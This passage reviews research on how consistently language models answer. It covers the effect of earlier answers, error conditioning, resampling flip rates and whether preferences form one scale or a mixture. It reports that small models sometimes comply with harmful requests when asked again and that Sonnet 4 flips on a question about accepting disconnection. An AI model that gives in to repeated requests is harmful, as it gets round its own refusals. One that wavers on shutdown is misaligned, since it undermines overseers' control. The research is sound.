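The scores measure how confident the text sounds. A response that opens cautiously and ends by stating the same view plainly would count as entrenched, and essays about contested questions are often written that way. On forecasting questions, though, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions, so the entrenchment is probably more than a matter of style.

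### How much can one earlier answer do?

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reduced the early choice to a single token. The study covers 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each kind of subject. Asking every pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs.

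In each conversation, the opening instruction told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The first question followed, then an answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own, then the second question. Two versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token: the inserted answer was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Armstrong defined the coupling of a pair as

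$$\kappa = L_{\text{Yes}} - L_{\text{No}}$$

where $L_{\text{Yes}}$ is the log-odds that the model answers yes to the second question after the inserted "Yes", and $L_{\text{No}}$ is the same quantity after the inserted "No". A positive coupling means that the second answer moves in the same direction as the first. The results for seven of the models show how much they differed:

| Model | Average change in the probability of "yes" | Pairs with positive coupling | Coupling left after removing the shared direction |
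|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, before post-training | 15 points | 93% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9 points | 48% | −3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 points | 19% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 points | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 12 points | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% | 3% |

(A negative figure in the last column means that a slight effect in the opposite direction remained.)

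Apart from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, every model's average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points. Log-odds can make the effect look more consequential than it is. A drop of one unit in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but lowers 99% only to about 97%. When the post-trained models answered the second question on its own, they gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs. An earlier answer is therefore most likely to change a later one when the model's probabilities were already close to even.

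To see what the inserted answer did inside the network, Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes", which gave a direction in activation space for each question. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 on subjects not used to choose where in the network to look.

Averaging these directions over many questions gave one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then removed it by setting each activation's component along that direction to a constant throughout a band of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even when the analysis separated pairs by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction instead left 75 to 106% of the coupling. So answers about chess, tomatoes and politicians all seem to affect later answers through much the same internal signal.

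It is less certain what the signal represents. Armstrong removed it throughout the conversation, including while the network processed the second question, and in a few models this also changed answers to questions asked on their own. When a gentler version of the removal skipped the first token of the conversation, 16 of the 19 post-trained models kept at least 90% of their standalone answers, but Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% and Qwen3-4B kept 66%. In those two models, the signal appears to reflect a general leaning towards yes or no as well as the earlier answer.

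The negative couplings don't fit a simple account in which a model sticks to what it has said. Some make sense, since calling a tomato a fruit is a reason not to call it a vegetable. But every model answered the same questions, and the share of positive couplings ranged from 12% to 100%, so the meaning of the questions can't explain the differences between models.

Post-training seems to be part of the explanation. Armstrong pushed the activations a fixed distance along the shared direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. In Mistral-7B, it never moved the opposite way before post-training, but did so for 49% of questions afterward. The proportion also rose in the other two models Armstrong could compare before and after post-training.

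Changing only the opening instruction reversed the pattern in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Couplings were positive in 12% of pairs when the model was instructed to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it was instructed to answer as a helpful assistant. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten heads that accounted for the effect under the survey instruction pushed the second answer in the opposite direction under the assistant instruction. Armstrong made the same comparison in five other models, and in those the heads pushed in the same direction under both instructions.

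The Bayesian account explains why an earlier answer should affect later ones better than it explains what the effect will be. What an answer reveals depends on who gives it, so a new role may change the answer's meaning. But this gives no reason to expect a reversal across most pairs in one model and not in the others.

Armstrong also inserted the first answers, including some the model would almost never have sampled, and switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. Because the answers were one word long, the models had no room to revise them.

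### Conditioning on one's own errors

On the Bayesian account, a transcript full of mistakes is evidence that its writer makes mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt gave a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

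The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With a correct history, these large models were almost perfect, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on geometry problems fell by 37% on average when the researchers presented a wrong answer as the model's own. In tests on smaller models, accuracy fell further with almost every repetition of the wrong answer. How often a small model solved a problem unaided barely predicted whether it would solve it after seeing a wrong answer.

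Nam and colleagues also tested 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers may track their staff. Each model took its less usual side in under 5% of samples. The figure rose to 28% when the conversation showed the model having already taken that side, and to 18% when a user took that side instead. They were surprised that a model could defer more to words falsely attributed to it than to the user. Even so, the models still took their usual side in most samples. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.1, which hides some of the variation users would see.

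An early choice can shape later ones even when it isn't an error. When researchers showed the models a working but eccentric solution to a programming problem, the models often copied it. On three of the five problems, Sonnet 4.6 produced the same program in all 50 samples after seeing such a solution as its own earlier answer. Without it, the model had written between 3 and 27 different programs for each of those problems. In open-ended conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 samples, but only about eight after seeing one of its replies five times. The earlier text evidently serves both as evidence about the writer, as in the Bayesian account, and as something to copy, though these experiments can't separate the two effects.

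### When a response recovers

Sinha and colleagues found that the effect of past errors disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. They suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue a flawed text in the most likely way. Software also usually deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals. In models without a reasoning mode, deleting the history also reduced the effect, while asking them to check their answers only partly helped.

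Many reasoning models also backtrack within a response. They write "Wait", say what is wrong with the last few lines and try again. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, because if the text so far looks like it was written by someone who checks their work, a correction is likely to follow a mistake. Models often backtracked in this way from the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted, and the reasoning returned to its earlier course after a few lines. But backtracking isn't dependable, and the flawed reasoning that Cox and colleagues planted changed more than half of some models' answers.

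In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked in token probabilities for signs that wrong answers usually come from an early wrong turn that the model never corrects. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's uncertainty whether a response would end in a wrong answer. They called failures committed if the first few hundred or thousand tokens predicted failure better than the whole response did, and persistently uncertain if the whole response predicted it better. Failures were committed in 14 of the 23 combinations of model and test, and persistently uncertain in the other nine.

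The evidence for early commitment is weak. The pooled advantage of the early tokens was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 combinations it was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers report that all 14 show an advantage, but they assigned the label using that same advantage. Their labels also describe whole sets of responses, so they don't show whether any particular response was beyond recovery.

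Regenerating part of a response is a more direct test. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each response three quarters of the way through, sampled a new ending and checked whether it gave the same answer. They used five reasoning models and four sets of hard maths and science problems, and considered only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

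Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad science problems, 66% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones reappeared. Nemotron 2 9B had the smallest gap, 45% against 38%, on the same problems. The pattern held even on problems that a model got wrong more than half the time. Self-consistency is the practice of sampling many answers and taking the most common. Iwase and colleagues use this pattern to improve it, giving more weight to answers that reappear. In the median case, their method matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

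It would be natural to conclude that wrong answers tend to correct themselves, but that doesn't follow. The old ending and the new one are both random draws from the same prefix, so either could have come first. Across all samples, changes from right to wrong must therefore be about as common as changes from wrong to right. (They need not be exactly equal, because the position of the cut depends on how long the original response turned out to be.)

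Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of samples, and the reappearance rates are again 66% for correct answers and 22% for wrong ones. Then about 10% of all samples change from right to wrong. Accuracy stays at 30%, so about 10% also change from wrong to right, which is 15% of the wrong samples. Another 63% of the wrong samples change to a different wrong answer. Correct answers are more stable here largely because the problem has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones.

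A yes-or-no question about values has only two possible answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's samples favour closing the city centre to cars and 40% oppose it, and that 90% of the favourable answers reappear after a cut. Then 6% of all samples change from favourable to opposed. About the same number must change the other way to keep the 60/40 split, so roughly 85% of the opposed answers reappear. The more common answer always reappears at a higher rate, whether or not it is the better one.

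## How often do value judgements change between samples?

If 40% of a model's samples oppose closing a city centre to cars and the rest support it, two people who ask for its advice will get opposite answers about half the time, compared with about one time in 50 if only 1% oppose it. Several research groups have sampled models repeatedly to see how often their value judgements change. Their headline figures run from a few per cent of prompts to more than half, and much of that range arises because the groups counted different things.

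### Counting flips

A flip rate is the share of prompts on which a model's samples did not all agree. It rises with the number of samples, because each new sample is another chance for a rare answer to appear. If a yes-or-no question gets its less common answer with probability $q$, then $n$ samples include both answers with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n-q^n$$

| Probability of the less common answer | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 20 samples |
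|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 100% |

A model that departs from its usual answer one time in 20 would have a flip rate of 14% with three samples per prompt and 64% with 20. The average share of samples that give the most common answer depends much less on the number of samples, so it is better for comparing studies.

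### Refusals in four small models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how consistently four models refuse harmful requests. The models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larsen ran 876 requests from two standard test sets on each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

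| Model | Flip rate, all 20 responses | Flip rate, five responses at temperature 0 | Flip rate, five responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 9% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 5% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28% | 12% | 18% |

On average, 24.9% of requests got more than one label across their 20 responses. This flip rate includes any change of label, even from a refusal to a partial answer. It falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The average request got its most common label in about 95% of responses, so these models usually behaved the same way from one sample to the next.

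Some of the flips came from the labelling. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 wrote exactly the same text five times for 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave nine of them mixed labels. For Llama this happened on only one request in 643. Larsen also had a second judge label the Llama and Qwen 2.5 responses. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. That probably overcorrects, because judges tend to disagree about responses that really are borderline.

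Even rare compliance matters if a user can keep asking. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model complied at least once. For the median combination among these, a user would need two attempts on average to get compliance. The model therefore complied at least half the time in about half of these combinations, which means many of them involved requests that it didn't reliably refuse.

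### Rankings of values in long answers

Refusing is only one kind of value judgement, and a model may weigh values differently in an essay than in a one-line decision. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied long answers from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose a health condition, and 63 questions about public issues such as guns and automation. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that best reflected its own values.

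Ten long answers were sampled at temperature 0.9. GPT-4o then split each answer into arguments and matched each argument to values from a list of 301, such as honesty and privacy. A value ranked higher if it tended to appear earlier. Nair and Wang calculated the average correlation between the answers' rankings. Post-training made the rankings more consistent. The rankings were also more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for public issues, so the researchers conclude that models' values are steadier in everyday matters.

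That conclusion is doubtful because the two sets differ in size. Each ranking pools the answers to a whole set of questions, and an average over 63 questions is noisier than an average over 1,360. The public-issue rankings would therefore agree less even if the model were equally consistent on both sets. Pooling can also hide changes, since a model could reverse its position on many dilemmas and still produce similar rankings if the reversals cancelled out. GPT-4o's choice among 301 overlapping values adds more noise.

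Nair and Wang also found only a weak correlation between the values implied by long answers and those implied by one-line choices. This is a difference between two ways of asking, so it could exist even in a model whose answers to each never varied between samples.

### Does emoji prediction reveal anything about values?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave stable answers to maths problems but inconsistent answers on a subjective task. The researchers ran each query five times at temperature 0.2, and more than half of the queries on the subjective task got inconsistent answers. A query counted as inconsistent if even one of its five answers differed, so the models could produce this result by departing from their usual answer about one time in eight.

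The subjective task was to predict which emoji went with a tweet. We can learn little about values from it, because choosing between emojis rarely means favouring one moral consideration over another. Each tweet has one recorded correct emoji, but several may suit it almost equally well. The comparison does show that a model can vary a lot at a low temperature when several answers are about equally good, which is true of many moral questions but not usually of maths problems.

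The same study includes a much larger survey that does concern values. Zhang and colleagues put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to 106 models. They asked each question in 625 invented situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a spread of 0.48 across situations, six times that of GPT-4.1. This spread mostly measures how the model responds to its circumstances and shouldn't be read as a flip rate, because the calculation averages over the probabilities of the possible answers within each situation. A person whose answers depended on whether they had just lost their job would also have a large spread.

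### Larger models

Evidence suggests that larger models usually answer plain questions consistently but are less consistent when they give graded moral ratings. Graham and colleagues found full agreement on most questions across twenty samples, which is among the more reassuring results because a rare answer had many chances to appear.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts on each of 200 personal dilemmas at temperature 0.4. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the verdicts match and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five possible verdicts:

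$$NE = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave verdict $k$. One dissenting verdict among 15 gives about 0.15. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, so its typical level of disagreement was about one dissent per dilemma. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.093, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055 and GPT-4.1 0.043. GPT-4.1 would get this average if it gave one dissenting verdict on about three dilemmas in ten and none on the rest.

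In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In one set of scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models rated on a five-point scale how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, for the disease and for being denied the transplant. They also chose who should get the kidney, with a random draw as one option.

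The researchers ran ten separate sessions for each version of a scenario. The median share of the most common answer was between 63 and 84%, depending on the question. At those levels, two sessions would give different answers at least 27 to 47% of the time. But this counts a change from 4 to 5 on the scale as a different answer, even though both ratings mean the patient is responsible. The prompts also cast the model as a participant in a study, which may have encouraged it to answer as different people would.

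Despite this variation, the models mostly held patients responsible for their behaviour, with an average rating of 4.43 against 4.42 for people. But they chose to allocate the kidney at random, while most people in the original study gave it to the less culpable patient. Individual ratings can therefore vary a good deal while the model keeps favouring one consideration over another, as the working definition of a value requires.

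### Which prompts flip?

In Larsen's experiment, flips were concentrated in a minority of requests. For Llama, the average request got its most common label 94.4% of the time. If every request had the same 5.6% chance of getting a different label on each run, about 68% of requests would flip at least once in twenty runs, and only about 0.4% would get a different label five or more times. In fact, 27% flipped at least once, and 10% got a different label five or more times.

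Many of the divided requests involved copyright. On a scale where 1 means all twenty labels matched, the 112 copyright requests averaged 0.57, compared with 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm. One request for copyrighted material got two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full answers. Larsen suggests that the models are unsure whether copying protected text is harmful at all. The labels may also vary because a model can easily half-fulfil such a request by summarising the text or quoting a few lines. Requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others.

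Larsen also reports that models were less stable on requests they complied with more often (correlations from −0.47 to −0.70, depending on the model), and takes this as a sign that they waver on borderline requests. But arithmetic almost guarantees some such correlation. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the most common label has a share of 95%. If it complies six times out of 20, the share can't be above 70%. Any model that mostly refuses will look less stable as its compliance rate rises towards 50%.

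The general claim that flips happen where a model is nearly evenly divided is circular in the same way, because for resampling it is true by definition. It is informative only if the division also predicts something else, such as what happens when the wording changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this and found that dilemmas with more disagreement between reruns were also more likely to flip when someone edited the story. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the most fragile.

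A model whose answers are evenly divided is therefore easier to sway, but one that answers consistently across reruns of the same prompt can still change its answer if the question changes enough. In 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived small edits but flipped when the researchers retold the story from another point of view.

### Does reasoning make answers steadier?

How often they change depends on the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) drew 100 samples for each combination of model and wording on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian answer saves the five in both cases.

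On the trolley problem, all four OpenAI models gave almost entirely utilitarian answers to some wordings. With other wordings, they sometimes refused or gave undecided answers, though the reasoning models did so less often.

On the footbridge dilemma, by contrast, the reasoning models varied more between samples. The models without reasoning gave no utilitarian answers, except for GPT-4o-mini on one neutral wording. The reasoning models gave utilitarian answers in 43 to 71% of samples when the prompt described the scenario. At those rates, two samples from the same prompt would disagree on whether to push the person 41 to 50% of the time. The models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. But a sampled chain of thought may include the argument for saving five people in only some responses, while a model without one may go straight to a firm prohibition on pushing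 people.

More variation between samples isn't necessarily a fault when a dilemma is hard, because a model that always gives the same answer may be ignoring one side of it.

Reasoning can also change a model's usual answer without necessarily changing how much its answers vary between samples. When Hosseini and colleagues turned reasoning on, most model families held the patient more responsible, which brought them closer to people's ratings. The models' choices about the kidney either moved further towards a random draw or did not change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that explicit deliberation made verdicts on personal dilemmas only slightly more stable. Whether reasoning makes a model's preferences fit together better across many choices is a separate question.

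### Bias and variance

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers at different times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how widely its answers are spread around that average.

They use several versions of this split, of which the one based on the Brier score is the easiest to calculate by hand. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option. Let $f$ be the same kind of list for one sampled answer, and $\hat f$ the average of $f$ over many samples. Then

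$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. Suppose that four models each answer the same two yes-or-no questions many times:

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
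|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on one question, always wrong on the other | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half the time on both | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten on both | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 90% |
| Right one time in ten on both | 3.6 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 10% |

In the second row, a question with the correct answer $y = (1, 0)$ has an average answer of $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the squared bias is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Each answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5. The error is therefore 1 per question, and two such questions give a total error of 2.

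The first two models are wrong equally often, but resampling would help only with the second. The last two have the same variance but very different error-incoherence, because error-incoherence describes a model's errors rather than all its answers. For yes-or-no questions, it is the probability that a second sample would be right, given that the first was wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time on every question would therefore have an error-incoherence of 99%, though most users would call it very consistent.

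Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Part of their evidence is that error-incoherence rose with model size in Qwen3 models on the hardest questions, although the trend was noisy, and it fell on easy questions. Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more accurate and less variable, as long as its consistent errors disappear faster than its inconsistent ones.

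### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, sampling each question at least 30 times. Across exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. But when the models were given a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy improved and errors became slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4.

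These findings seem to conflict because they come from different comparisons. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so comparing questions by reasoning length partly compares them by difficulty. The researchers therefore also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, so that both halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were much more incoherent in the longer half, a difference that question difficulty can't explain.

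It still doesn't follow that extra reasoning caused the incoherence. Within one question, a chain of thought may run long because an early step went wrong, or because two calculations disagreed and the model kept trying to reconcile them. A larger budget gives more room to every chain, including those that were going well, and the model can use some of it to check its work. So even if longer chains are less coherent, a larger budget won't necessarily make the model less coherent.

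Some invented numbers show how both findings can hold at once. Suppose that half of a model's chains on a question go smoothly and half get tangled:

| | Smooth chains | Tangled chains | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget: average length | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Small budget: usual answer | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Large budget: average length | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 6,500 tokens |
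| Large budget: usual answer | 92% | 65% | 78.5% |

At either budget, the longer chains are less consistent. But the larger budget makes both kinds of chain longer and more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues think better backtracking and error correction probably explain the benefit of larger budgets. They couldn't confirm this because companies don't publish how their budgets work. They counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", as a rough sign of backtracking, and found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU. The benefit of a larger budget was also much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long chains, so increasing the budget left much of the inconsistency in place.

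For the exam questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so some of the variation in the results comes from the prompt. For the questions about AI safety, they resampled an unchanged prompt. These questions, on subjects such as whether a model would accept being shut down, are the closest to value judgements. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, so the researchers used the option that the test's makers had labelled as safe. Errors again tended to be more incoherent after longer reasoning, but the results were noisier, and the published plots leave out the question sets with no noticeable trend.

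When the researchers removed the answer options, they no longer had a correct answer from which to measure bias, so they converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. Answers to questions with longer reasoning were generally more spread out. This spread is weaker evidence of conflicting values than a flip between yes and no, since two answers can make different points in support of the same position.

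The clearest flip was on a two-option question about being disconnected, where Sonnet 4 switched between the options on almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it is an extreme case.

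## Is the variation noise around one set of preferences, or a mixture of several?

A model's answers to a question can split the same way whether it has one mild preference with noise or two firm, opposite sets of preferences, so sampling that question more won't show which account is right. The two accounts can differ only across several connected choices, because each limits how the answers to one choice can combine with the answers to others.

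### A single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that a model has one set of preferences. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They presented every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked "A" counted as indifferent.

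They then fitted a random utility model, in which each option has a score plus random noise and the higher total wins. In their version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the total for outcome $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

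Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If both variances are 1, a gap of 0.36 between the means gives a 60/40 split, and a gap of 3.3 gives 99/1. On this view, a value is weakly held when the gap is small.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The noise has the same spread for every token, and the temperature sets that spread. A random utility model therefore always fits one-token answers to a single prompt. But an outcome's score could change in another prompt, next to a different alternative, and Mazeika and colleagues tested whether it stays the same.

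The researchers found that a single set of means and variances predicted choices on left-out pairs more accurately as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, also became rarer, and in the largest models the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or relabelled the options. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

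*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of left-out choices between countries, religions, animal species or policies.

These accuracy figures are weaker evidence for a single scale than they seem, because they depend only on which option a model usually chose. Suppose that 70% of a model's samples follow one ordering and the other 30% follow its exact reverse. Every pair would then split 70/30, and a single scale could predict the usual choice in all of them.

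The low rate of cycles is more informative. If each of three separate choices goes the usual way with probability $p$, and the usual choices fit one ordering, the probability of a cycle is $p(1-p)$. That is 21% for the 70/30 model and 25% for one that tosses a coin. A rate below 1% therefore rules out such a mixture for most triples of outcomes, which must have contained a clear favourite or a clear loser. But we would expect this from a list with outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, which almost any persona would rank the same way. The models' answers to contested moral choices could still come from a mixture of preferences.

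Researchers use the single scale to infer preferences that a model has never stated, so it matters whether the scale is real. Using this method, they found that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The scale also seems to have limited influence outside forced choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, which may differ from what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked high or low on that model's own scale. Other language models, judging blind, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When models were simply urged to do well, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time.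 The rankings could still be meaningful, since an assistant that tries equally hard for every user would give the same result.

### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Now suppose that a city is choosing between closing its centre to cars (A), charging drivers to enter (B) and changing nothing (C). Each of a model's samples follows one of three orderings, all equally likely:

| Ordering, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
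|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Usual choice** | A, two times in three | B, two times in three | C, two times in three |

Each ordering is consistent, but the language model as a whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. The statistical model used by Mazeika and colleagues can't produce this pattern. In their formula, A beats B more than half the time only if A has the higher mean, whatever the variances are, and A's mean can't be higher than B's if B's is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's.

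A mixture of orderings has limits too. Any single ordering can agree with at most two of the three choices that make up a cycle, so

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

The example reaches this limit exactly. If each option beat the next 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of orderings could produce.

The two views also overlap. If we draw a noisy score for every option at once, the scores put the options in some order, so noise around a single scale is itself a mixture of orderings, in which orderings close to the central one are the most common. The two views differ on whether a model's orderings cluster around one centre or around several very different ones.

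### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the variation reflects a mixture of several sets of preferences. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items that the models compared in pairs. In the two judgement tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should kill. In the two factual tasks, they chose the American city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each prompt, presented the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters.

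Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a model chooses $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least ½, the condition requires

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

So if a model chooses the first person over the second 80% of the time, and the second over the third 60% of the time, it must choose the first over the third at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this requirement and compared it with the shortfall in simulated choices, where the win probability depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than chance could explain, and it remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

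They then fitted a mixture in which each choice first picks a component $k$, with probability $\pi_k$, and then follows that component's own scores $\theta$:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard random utility model with equal noise on every option. The $\alpha_k$ term allows some choices to be coin tosses. The researchers summarised the result as an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This number is 2 for two components of equal weight and about 1.4 if one of the two has 90% of the weight.

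| Model | Components, moral dilemmas | Components, city populations | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 7.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 | 8.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 | 3.9 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 9.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 8.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.3 points |

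(The last column gives the average shortfall beyond that in the simulated data, in percentage points. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas did not converge properly.)

Some of the components are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The same method found three components in human votes on these dilemmas. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ordering, and the second, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 3 12B's components make less sense; one spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a pushchair.

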